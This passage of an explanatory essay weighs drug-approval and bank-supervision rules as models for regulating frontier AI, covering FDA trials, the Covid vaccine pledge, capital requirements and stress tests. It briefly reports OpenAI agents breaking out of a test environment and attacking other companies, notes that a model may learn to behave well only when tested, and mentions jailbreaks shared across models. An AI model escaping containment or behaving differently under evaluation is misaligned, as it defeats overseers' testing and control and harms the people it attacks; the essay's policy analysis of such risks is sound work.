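Rivalry may not have caused Merck's reading of the first trial, but it made a heart warning very expensive because patients could switch to Celebrex. In the other three cases, the pressure came mostly from customers, frightened parents or a company's own wish for sales. This weakens the comparison with an AI race but does little to weaken the case for approval, because a regulator that demands proof does not need to know why a company is in a hurry. Cutter and Vioxx are more awkward for supporters of approval, because the regulator also hurried in the Cutter case and the decisive evidence about Vioxx arrived after it was on sale.

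### How a drug wins approval

The 1962 law led to the system that the FDA uses today, and regulators elsewhere follow much the same steps.

| Step | What the company does | What the regulator wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Tests the substance on cells and animals | Is it safe enough to try on people? |
| Phase 1 trial | Gives it to perhaps 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? |
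| Phase 2 trial | Gives it to up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? |
| Phase 3 trial | Compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients | Does it work, and do the benefits outweigh the harm? |
| Review | Submits all its results and details of its manufacturing | Should it go on sale, for which patients and with what warnings? |
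| Monitoring after sale | Reports harm to patients and runs any further trials the regulator requires | Does it have rarer or slower effects that the trials missed? |

The FDA can stop a drug at two main points: before the first person takes it and before it goes on sale. Its doctors, chemists and statisticians examine the company's data themselves. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Most of the others fail because they don't work well enough or are unsafe, and without trials companies might have sold some of them.

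The size of a drug trial limits which side effects it can rule out. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, we can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar people (the limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients). A side effect that affects 1 person in 10,000 will probably go unnoticed until after the drug is on sale, and so will one that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts.

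Monitoring after sale is therefore essential, but it is the weakest part of the system. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Companies have less incentive to finish these studies than the trials required for approval, because they can already sell the drug.

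### How approval changes the race

Drug makers still race each other, and the first to win approval can make a fortune. But they cannot sell a drug without proof of safety, even if they develop it first, which removes most of the advantage of rushing, as in the two-developer game. They can still rush the trials, and the regulator can rush its review, particularly when it has a deadline.

Carpenter and Ezell, researchers at Harvard, describe two further effects on companies. Companies test more than they otherwise would, because a regulator usually asks for more evidence than a company would want for its own purposes. Even a very profitable company also has good reason not to mislead the regulator, because new drugs earn more than old ones and so it will soon need another approval. The second effect might be stronger in AI, where developers release new models every few months.

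Requiring approval also produces knowledge about whether products work. The AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024), a memo based on discussions among experts on drugs and AI, lists this as one of the main benefits of approval, alongside safety. Before 1962, doctors often could not tell whether a medicine worked, because no one was required to find out. AI customers are in a similar position when they rely on developers' own test results to choose between models.

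Medicine offers some evidence against critics' warning that a country with strict rules will lose its industry to countries with lax ones. European regulators used to accept smaller trials than the FDA did, and summaries of data where the FDA wanted full reports. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe then moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider Europe's rules stricter. A company that wanted to sell in the United States had to meet the FDA's standard anyway, which must have made it easier for other governments to ask for the same. This would carry over to AI only if foreign developers needed American customers as much as foreign drug makers do, and it would not affect a government building AI for its own army.

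### The vaccine makers' pledge

Covid-19 put the drug approval system under extreme pressure. In the summer of 2020 President Trump suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November, and in August Russia approved one before completing a large trial. On 8 September the heads of nine competing companies publicly pledged to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a Phase 3 trial, designed to meet the requirements of regulators such as the FDA, had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GSK, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi.

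All nine vaccine makers kept their 2020 pledge not to seek authorisation until a large trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. Pfizer's chief executive had hoped to know by the end of October whether the vaccine worked, but Pfizer and BioNTech did not apply to the FDA until 20 November, when they had results from a trial with about 44,000 participants. Moderna applied ten days later. The FDA authorised both vaccines in December.

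The pledge was easy to keep because the FDA was going to require the same thing. In October it told the companies that it wanted at least two months of safety data after the final dose for half of their volunteers. Any company that applied early would probably have been turned down and hurt its reputation. The companies could also see whether a rival had broken the pledge, since an application would have been front-page news. They all needed people to trust vaccines, and one bad product could have frightened the public away from all of them. A company that came second could still sell its vaccine, because governments had ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance, in the United States through Operation Warp Speed.

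It is hard to say how much each of these mattered, but the regulator was probably indispensable. AI developers can make similar pledges, and they too would suffer if one company's accident turned the public against AI. But a company that breaks its pledge can still sell its model.

### Proposals for approving AI models

The idea reached a wide audience in May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most capable models. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an agency like the FDA. In a January 2022 poll cited in the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency?*, 52% of respondents already favoured a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs.

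Researchers then began to work out what such an agency could borrow from drug regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, applied the FDA's methods to foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build their own products. A regulator might have to approve adapted versions as well as the original model, because a hospital or bank that adapts a model can add risks its developer never tested for.

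The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the FDA's main strength is its control over entry to the market, which gives companies a strong motive to comply with its other requirements. The institute regards "an FDA for AI" as a blunt metaphor and is more interested in particular powers than in copying the whole agency. Its most distinctive suggestion concerns effectiveness, which Congress added to the FDA's review in 1962. The institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argues that regulators need to judge safety and effectiveness together, and that AI policy has concentrated on risk while paying too little attention to whether the systems work. A small risk may be worth taking for a tool that finds tumours, but not for one that does nothing useful.

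Carpenter and Ezell are more cautious. They define approval regulation as the power to require tests combined with the power to decide from the results whether a product may go ahead. Many AI rules grant only the first. They conclude that the conditions for effective approval of frontier AI may not exist yet, mainly because there are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk and because the tests would be hard to enforce. But drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they think lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, could teach regulators what they need to know. They acknowledge that the worst AI risks might do irreversible damage while regulators were learning. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a schedule for this preparation, with three steps to take at once and four more to pursue before any approval rule applies to frontier models.

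By 2026 Amodei, the head of a frontier developer, was arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the dangers of AI had become clear enough for binding rules, though transparency had been the right policy while they were still vague. He compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and based his plan on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified outside tester, either a government agency or a private body that the government inspects, would check every AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block the release or reverse it.

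Amodei's version would require much less of a developer than the FDA requires of a drug maker. The developer would not have to show that its model is useful, or that it is safe in any respect beyond those four. Amodei also wants legal protection against political favouritism. He complains that drug regulators are too sceptical and will be too slow for the medicines AI helps to invent.

### American review before release in late 2026

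The US government reviews some models before release, but it has nothing like the FDA's legal power over drugs. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

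On 2 June, the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

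Within weeks the government found another way to stop a release. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said it could not enforce such a rule and had to shut the models down. After private talks with the White House, Anthropic brought Fable back weeks later with tighter limits on what it would do. OpenAI also delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that recounted these events in July, called the result a licensing system in disguise. It opposes an FDA for AI, but considers secret and informal review worse in some ways. Nobody knows what would make a model safe enough, and a company has no clear way to appeal. The FDA, by contrast, tells a drug maker why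 it rejected a drug.

In September a coalition urged the president to release the framework, which was still confidential, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working that month on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The bill has not become law. When AI executives visited the White House on 29 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Six companies signed the White House accord on AI safety that day. Its commitments are voluntary, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

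The United States therefore has both parts of an approval system, but testing is voluntary for companies, and the president has had to improvise the veto from trade law. No public standard connects the testing to the veto, so the system is a poor trial of what supporters of approval are proposing.

### Is a model enough like a drug?

Every pill of a given drug and strength is the same, so what happens to one patient is evidence about the next. But a developer can change an AI model after approval by training it further, and customers can change what it does by connecting it to other software. Carpenter and Ezell ask when these changes make the model a new product that needs its own approval.

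The FDA already faces this problem because it regulates medical devices that use AI, and it had approved more than 800 of them by May 2024, as *Certified Safe* notes. A maker can submit a plan for future changes with its original application, then update the software within agreed limits without applying again. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, both before and after sale. One idea is for developers of foundation models to voluntarily give the agency confidential files on their models. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compared such a developer to the maker of a gel capsule, who can tell the FDA what the capsule contains without telling the drug company that uses it.

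These devices have defined medical uses, though. A general-purpose model may write software and give legal advice, so a regulator cannot measure one outcome and compare it with a placebo. The statistics are also harder, even though testers can run far more conversations than any trial could have patients, and without hurting anyone. By the same rule of three, 3 million test conversations with no dangerous answer would put the rate below about one in a million. But that holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones, and people who want a dangerous answer will search for the wording that produces it. Even at a rate of one in a million, a service that handles a billion conversations a day would give 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

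Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that a model may learn in training to behave well when someone is testing it, which no drug does. These are good reasons to doubt that a regulator could certify a frontier model as safe the way it certifies a drug. They matter less for a narrower rule like Amodei's, in which the regulator tests for a few specified abilities and blocks a model that has them without adequate safeguards. Such tests can still miss dangers, but the government can act on the ones they find.

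Some AI risks also arise before release. A failed drug does no harm on the shelf, but a thief who copies an unreleased model can use it immediately. The model can also do damage itself if its developer lets it act inside the company. A rule about sales would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which were still in a test environment when they broke out in July and attacked other companies.

Drug law suggests an answer, because the FDA's first veto comes before human trials, long before any sale. Governments could likewise require permission before a very large training run, or before a new model works unsupervised on its developer's own systems. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues that the AI Now Institute quotes, proposed a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and possibly another to develop one. A regulator might be able to detect unlicensed training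 because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, it takes so much computing power that data centre owners may notice. Internal use would be harder to see from outside, and a developer that uses its newest model to build the next one can benefit from rushing without selling anything.

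## The case for treating AI like banking: supervision of shared risk

Unlike drug regulators, who examine products, bank supervisors examine whole companies, and they keep doing so whether or not a company has anything new to sell. Supervising AI developers this way would therefore also cover models they use only internally. Supporters also see a more basic similarity between banks and AI developers, which are both private companies that compete hard and could harm everyone if several of them failed at once.

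Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, describes how AI developers could fail together. A jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, may work on several companies' models because the companies build them in similar ways. The companies also share cloud providers, training data and safety tests. An inspector who checked one company at a time could find each one sound and still miss a weakness they all share. Mehta thinks AI governance has the same gap that bank regulation had before 2008, when regulators looked at single firms and paid little attention to risks building up across the industry.

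Financial regulators already worry about AI as a shared risk. Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that cross borders. In August 2026 he told finance ministers that cyberattacks using frontier AI were the most immediate concern for the global financial system, and asked firms to prepare for disruption at many companies at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Anthropic had agreed in May to brief the FSB on weaknesses its model had found, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026).

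### Why competition makes gambling attractive

Suppose a bank lends 100, of which 5 is its owners' money and 95 comes from depositors, who earn no interest. A safe loan repays 106. A gamble repays 115 or 80 with equal chance, so on average it returns 97.5, less than the bank lent. But the owners don't bear all of the loss. If the gamble pays off, they keep 20 after repaying the depositors. If it fails, they get nothing, and the depositors or their insurer lose 15. The owners expect 10 from the gamble and 11 from the safe loan, so they choose the safe loan.

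Then rival banks start to offer cheaper loans, and the safe loan repays only 102. The owners now expect only 7 from it, so they gamble, even though the gamble is no better than before. If they had put in 20 of their own money, they would expect 22 from the safe loan and 17.5 from the gamble, so they would still make the safe loan.

| Owners' money | Safe loan repays | Owners expect from safe loan | Owners expect from gamble | Choice |
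|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 106 | 11 | 10 | Safe loan |
| 5 | 102 | 7 | 10 | Gamble |
| 20 | 102 | 22 | 17.5 | Safe loan |

When the safe loan repays 106, owners prefer it if they have more than 3 of their own money in the bank. If competition lowers the repayment to 102, they need more than 11. Tougher competition therefore calls for a higher capital requirement.

The economist Michael Keeley set out a version of this theory in 1990. He argued that a bank's licence is valuable because it brings in profits for years, and the owners lose it if the bank fails. Competition reduces those profits, so the owners have less to protect. In 2000 Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz added that capital is expensive, so a high capital requirement also reduces future profits, which can undo part of its benefit. They recommended combining capital requirements with a limit on the interest banks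 pay to attract deposits, which restrains the competition directly. Economists have since tested the theory on real banks, with mixed results.

If the theory holds for AI, a developer that has fallen behind and is running out of cash may be the most tempted to gamble, because it has less to lose from an accident than a leader with a profitable business.

### The mortgage boom as a race

Between 2002 and 2007, American mortgage lenders competed for market share by lending to people who were less and less likely to repay. They sold most of the loans to Wall Street banks, which bundled them into securities for investors, so the lenders had little reason to care whether the loans were repaid. Subprime mortgages, which go to people with poor credit records, grew from less than a tenth of new mortgages in 2002 to about a fifth in 2006.

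Countrywide Financial, the largest mortgage lender, wanted 30% of the market and had a policy of matching its competitors' terms. Under such a policy, the most careless lender sets the standard for the others. In 2006 Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, wrote in an email that one of the company's own loans was the most toxic product he had seen in his years in the business. Countrywide kept making risky loans into 2007. The Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $18 billion on American mortgages in 2007, later told its shareholders that it had expanded its bond business, including mortgage securities, to catch up with rivals.

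The way people were paid made this worse. Brokers earned a fee for each loan they arranged, and traders received yearly bonuses on profits that later turned into losses. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks, collapsed in 2008. Three Harvard researchers calculated that the top five executives at the two banks took out a combined $2.4 billion or so in bonuses and share sales from 2000 to 2008. The executives lost a great deal on the shares they still held, so they cannot all have expected the crash.

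In July 2007 Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for company takeovers, but mortgage bankers faced the same problem, because a bank that stopped early would lose business to the others. Prince resigned in November over mortgage losses, and the government put $45 billion into Citigroup the following year. Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, later recalled that Prince had asked him at a dinner in June 2007 whether regulators could order the banks not to take such risks. AI companies asked Washington for something similar in July 2026.

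Competition was only one cause. Credit was cheap, rating agencies gave top marks to bad securities, and many bankers thought the loans were safe. The economist Ross Levine points out in Freedom Frequency's *The Quiet Accumulation* that people could truthfully say in 2005 that American house prices had never had a sustained national fall since the war. A lender who concluded from this that the loans were safe was making a mistake rather than taking the deliberate gamble in the example. Making owners risk more of their own money discourages deliberate gambling, but does much less about dangers they don't see. AI developers could gamble deliberately or fail to see a danger.

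House prices fell by more than a quarter after 2006. Banks around the world held similar securities and had lent to each other, so losses at one raised doubts about the rest. Regulators had glimpsed this danger in 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. By October 2009 one in ten American workers was unemployed, and most of them had no involvement with subprime mortgages.

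### Deposit insurance and the gambling it invites

The United States had already built one defence against banks failing together. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, many because frightened depositors all wanted their money at once. The Banking Act of 1933 created federal deposit insurance, which began in January 1934 and covered up to $2,500 per depositor. Only nine insured banks failed that year. Depositors whose money was safe had no reason to join a run, so the insurance mostly prevented the failures it was meant to cover.

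But insured depositors also have no reason to ask what the bank does with their money. Levine argues that this does more harm than economists usually admit. Bankers take bets that lose money on average, as in the example, and banks also become worse run in general because lenders and depositors stop watching them.

This happened on a large scale at American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made mortgages. High interest rates had wiped out many owners' stakes by the early 1980s, and regulators let the associations stay open. In the example, owners with no stake left prefer the gamble because they expect 7.5 from it and only 2 from the safe loan at 102. Congress had raised the deposit insurance limit to $100,000 in 1980 and begun to remove the ceilings on deposit interest. A failing association could therefore keep attracting deposits by offering high rates, then put the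 money into speculative property. More than 1,000 associations failed between 1986 and 1995, at a cost to taxpayers of about $124 billion.

No government insures AI developers' investors, but an expectation of rescue would have a similar effect. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" borrowing for AI chips, and withdrew the remark after criticism. David Sacks replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Governments have made the same promise about banks, and it is hard to keep once a large part of the economy depends on the companies.

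### Capital rules and how banks worked around them

In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the richest countries, agreed on the first international capital requirement. Banks had to hold capital worth 8% of their assets, after weighting each asset by its supposed risk. A loan to a company counted in full, a mortgage counted half, and the bonds of rich countries' governments did not count.

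Banks soon found ways to reduce their capital requirement without reducing the risk. Promises to lend for up to a year needed no capital, so banks wrote promises that lasted 364 days. Mortgages offered a bigger saving. They had a weight of one half, so $100 of mortgages required $4 of capital. From 2001, American regulators gave top-rated mortgage securities a weight of one fifth, so $100 of those required only $1.60. A bank could exchange its mortgages for securities backed by mortgages and cut the capital it needed by 60%.

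The second Basel agreement, in 2004, let large banks calculate risk weights with their own models. Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, got permission to do this in June 2007. Under these models, it needed much less capital, and it announced a 30% increase in its dividend. That September, depositors queued in the street to withdraw their money.

The third agreement, Basel III, followed the crisis and raised the minimum for the best kind of capital, mainly shareholders' money, from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 7% including a buffer. The largest banks need more. A separate leverage minimum ignores risk weights, so banks cannot avoid it by choosing assets with low weights. Under a 2017 addition, a bank that uses its own models must count risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of the figure from the standard formula. Banks still try to lower their requirements. The extra requirement for the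 largest American banks depends partly on year-end measurements, so they can reduce it by shrinking for a few days in December. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would use averages over the year so that banks gain less by doing this.

In 2021 the Financial Stability Board evaluated the reforms for "too big to fail" banks. It found that these banks had much more capital, that investors had become less confident of a government rescue, and that the benefits to society clearly exceeded the costs. It also found that governments were still supporting failing banks and that some risk had moved to companies outside the banking rules. Banks kept lending through the Covid-19 recession, but this was a weak test of the capital rules because governments spent so much helping the banks' customers.

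### Stress tests and plans for failure

In early 2009 nobody knew which American banks were solvent, so investors avoided all of them. The Federal Reserve estimated that the 19 largest would lose about $600 billion over two years if the recession got much worse, and it published the results in May. Ten of the banks lacked the capital to absorb their share of the losses and had to raise about $75 billion more, including $34 billion for Bank of America. The Treasury promised to supply whatever they could not raise from investors. That promise made it safe for officials to publish bad news, and nearly all the banks raised the money privately.

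European regulators had no such fund behind their early tests, and the results were falsely reassuring. Ireland's two largest banks passed in July 2010, four months before the country needed an international rescue because of its banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July 2011 and collapsed that October.

A stress test can also become outdated. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee a large share of American mortgages, published its stress test in 2001 and hardly changed it while lending standards fell. Both companies were still passing in 2008, the year the government took them over. The Federal Reserve may now be moving in that direction. In September 2026 it voted 6–1 to ask for public comment on its models and scenarios every year and to average results over two years (Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).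 Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, had warned in February that public comment on the models would make the tests stagnate (Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*). The large banks all passed again in June, and Vigna (2026), in *Stress testing the stress tests*, asked whether the tests are severe enough.

Since 2010, large American banks have also had to write "living wills", which explain how the authorities could close them without a panic or a bailout. Regulators rejected five of these plans in 2016 as not credible. The Swiss government had a plan for winding up Credit Suisse, but when the bank was failing in March 2023, the government instead arranged for UBS to take it over, with public guarantees.

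The same month, nearly all of these defences failed at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had taken in large deposits from technology companies and bought long-term government-backed bonds, which it could hold with little capital because the borrowers were sure to repay. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose, and the rules let a bank of its size leave most of the loss out of its reported capital. It had grown so fast that it was not due for its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and on 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next day, then guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them.

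Rivalry had little to do with this failure, but its lesson about rules is still relevant to AI. The capital rules measured the risk that had caused the previous crisis, borrowers not repaying their loans, but not the risk that caused this failure.

### American capital rules in 2026

American regulators are now loosening capital requirements. In 2023 they had proposed raising them by 16% for large banks, and a softer version in 2024 would have raised them by 9% for the largest, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The 2023 proposal failed because Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026).

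In March 2026 the regulators instead proposed cutting capital requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next group and 7.8% for smaller ones, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). One of the largest banks that now needs $100 of capital would need $95.20. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*). One change would tighten the rules by making banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets count most bond losses of the kind Silicon Valley Bank left out, though they would get five years to adjust.

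Regulators have already lowered the leverage minimum for the biggest banks, effective April 2026. The Federal Reserve (2025) estimated that the requirement for whole banking groups would fall by less than 2%. But Governor Lisa Cook voted against the change, citing a staff projection that the requirement would fall by 28% for the subsidiaries that hold insured deposits, according to FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements*. Governor Stephen Miran defended the change, arguing that a minimum that ignores risk encourages banks to hold riskier assets.

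Bowman argues that excessive requirements made credit scarcer and pushed lending to companies with lighter regulation, a drawback the FSB had also noticed. Barr called the March proposals "unnecessary and unwise", and Davis-Diver (2026), in *The Best Protection Against Financial Crises Is Being Destroyed*, warned that banks with less capital start lending to riskier borrowers. The cuts are small compared with the increases after 2008, and the Federal Reserve promises in *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) that capital will remain substantially higher than before the crisis. In the example, a 5% cut would reduce a stake of 11 to about 10.5, which would lead a bank to gamble only if it was already close to doing so. The direction of the change is more worrying than its size, because nearly two decades after the crisis, the pressure on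 regulators comes mostly from those who want less capital. AI rules written after a scare would probably face the same pressure later.

### Borrowing the bank rules for AI

Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, proposes stress tests for AI companies in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»* ("AI companies need close supervision"; Hughes, 2026). He imagines AI systems taking control of power grids, payments or transport. Each company would have to show, in scenarios it had not seen beforehand, that its staff could override the system or switch it off. A new government office would run the tests and place supervisors inside the companies.

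The Federal Reserve publishes its scenarios before each stress test, although Hughes says it keeps them secret so that banks can't rehearse. For years it did withhold the details of its models. Secrecy would matter more for AI, because a developer could train a model on the published test.

Mehta goes further and translates six parts of Basel III into rules for AI that companies use internally.

| Bank rule | Mehta's AI counterpart | Closest thing today |
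|---|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing and tighter controls for riskier models | None |
| Extra capital for the most important banks | Strictest rules for developers whose failure would spread | EU rules for models with "systemic risk" |
| Buffers that grow during credit booms | Requirements that tighten when AI advances quickly | None |
| Public disclosure | Reports on computing power, test results and incidents | EU rules and companies' own reports |
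| Living wills | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model | Earlier company promises to pause |
| Experts at the central bank | A government unit that can check companies' claims | AI institutes in Britain, the US and the EU |

Mehta scores a model's risk by multiplying the computing power used to build it by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently it can act and one for how many systems and people it can reach. A model with a computing score of 100, an independence score of 0.5 and a reach score of 0.2 would get 10. If its developer connected it to more systems and its reach score rose to 0.8, its risk score would rise to 40, and the developer would have to test it more, isolate it more strictly from networks or release it more slowly. Developers would have a strong incentive to choose low scores, just as banks chose risk models that understated their risk, so Mehta wants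 standard tables that any trained evaluator would apply in the same way.

Among banking-style rules, requirements that tighten when the whole industry speeds up target racing most directly, because a developer would gain less by hurrying when its rivals hurry. But the regulator has to recognise a surge while it is happening, and AI can change a great deal in the few months a bank supervisor might spend on one review.

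Mehta also wants international baseline standards on the Basel model, and in 2023 Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed an AI body modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The Basel Committee writes standards that national regulators put into law, but it can't force any country to adopt them. China joined in 2009 and brought the last part of Basel III into force in January 2024, while the United States has still not adopted that part. So rival powers can share technical standards without a treaty, though they may be slow to apply them. China and the United States have more to lose by agreeing on AI than on bank capital, because both also want AI for their armed forces.

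Liability would put the developer's own money at risk, as capital requirements do for a bank. According to a summary by Delfineo (2026), Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times* argued in April 2026 that AI law should rely on liability more than on duties to warn, so that investors have a stake in safety. A law could also require developers to buy insurance against the damage they cause. Insurers would charge careless developers more and might refuse to cover the worst. However, insurers make money by spreading losses that happen at different times, and a fault in a model that thousands of businesses use could produce thousands of claims on the same day. In late 2025, several large insurers were asking American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

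### What would count as capital?

Capital can make a bank careful even when it is smaller than the bank's possible loss. In the example, the gamble can lose 20 of the 100 lent, but owners with slightly more than 11 at stake prefer the safe loan because what they could lose outweighs what they hope to gain from the gamble.

That works because the bank's gamble fails half the time. The rarer an accident is, the more a company must stand to lose before the threat affects its decisions. In the two-developer game, being careful became the better choice once a developer stood to lose more than 300 from an accident. If haste added a 1% chance of an accident instead of 10%, that threshold would be 3,000, or 30 times the prize. Amodei puts the possible damage from the internet takeover he fears at hundreds of billions of dollars. Few companies could pay that, and none could pay for the loss of millions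 of lives. Capital in the ordinary sense would therefore discourage frequent, moderate accidents much better than rare, enormous ones.

One way to enlarge the stake is to make the whole industry pay for large accidents, as American nuclear power plants have done since the 1970s. Each reactor carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident cost more than that, all the owners would have to contribute to a fund, for a total of about $16 billion. This gives every owner a reason to care whether the others run their plants safely. A pool of AI developers would be smaller and its members more alike, so an accident that emptied it might also bankrupt the companies meant to refill it.

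Mehta's capital buffers consist of testing, isolation and time rather than money. These can prevent an accident but can't cover the losses from one. Mehta admits that they are also much harder to verify than money, since an auditor can check a bank's accounts but has no equivalent for a model's safety. AI also has no lender of last resort. A central bank can stop a panic by lending freely to solvent banks, whereas no institution can call back a model that has spread across the internet. Mehta takes seriously the objection that such ratios and scores might only look rigorous and give people false confidence, and proposes trying the scores out in exercises before anyone relies on them.

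The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested making developers pay for disasters that nearly happen. Suppose an AI system escapes and does damage worth 1, but a court finds that there was a 1% chance of damage worth 1,000. The developer would pay 1 to its victims and another 10 as punishment for the risk. It could afford this, and it would be paying for the larger risk before the larger disaster happened. OpenAI's agents did little economic damage in July 2026, so almost all the damages in a case about them would be punishment for risk, and a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

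## The case against all three comparisons

Rules from arms control, drug law and banking would all need to be changed heavily to fit AI, and some critics think this shows that the comparisons were wrong. Companies build AI, anyone with the files can copy it, and people use it for almost every kind of work, while no weapon, drug or loan has all three of these features. Other critics accept that AI is a race and conclude that the United States should win it.

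The two positions are hard to reconcile. A country loses little by coming second if AI spreads through the economy like electricity. But if the first country to build superintelligence can dominate the rest, AI is more like a nuclear weapon than people who call it an ordinary technology admit.

### Why a weapon, a drug or a loan may be a poor guide

The nuclear comparison spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Within months, leading AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

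Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, reject the nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* for three reasons. Most uses of AI have nothing to do with weapons. Withholding chips works less well than withholding plutonium or enriched uranium, because smugglers have taken chips to China and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Even a crude first bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

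The last difference matters most for racing, because a country with the second-best AI would still have something very useful. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. That possibility deserves more weight now that AI does much of the work of building AI.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because people had to reorganise their work around them. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give society time to adapt. They also doubt that a developer can make a model safe by changing the model alone. A request for a persuasive email looks the same from a marketer as from a fraudster, so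 much of the defence has to come from email filters and banks. This is a serious problem for proposals to certify models as regulators approve drugs.

Slow adoption offers less protection from models that do damage before anyone adopts them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Still, better security at the companies the agents attacked might have stopped them, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that kind of defence.

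Each precedent relies on something that AI may lack:

| Precedent | What its rules rely on | The difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Bomb material is scarce, and inspectors can measure it | People can copy a model at almost no cost |
| Medicines | A drug has a fixed composition and a stated use | Customers alter models and use them for almost anything |
| Banking | Auditors can count likely losses in money | Nobody has an agreed measure of a model's danger |

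In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) identifies three neglected parts of the nuclear comparison: command, safety and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. On command, she compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of frontier developers, who decide when to release a model. Each can endanger millions of people, but a released model does its harm later, when people misuse it. She quotes two writers in *Foreign Affairs* who criticize the nuclear analogy and find "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a powerful and adaptable tool. A developer that publishes a model's files loses the control that a president keeps over an unused bomb, because it can't get the files back.

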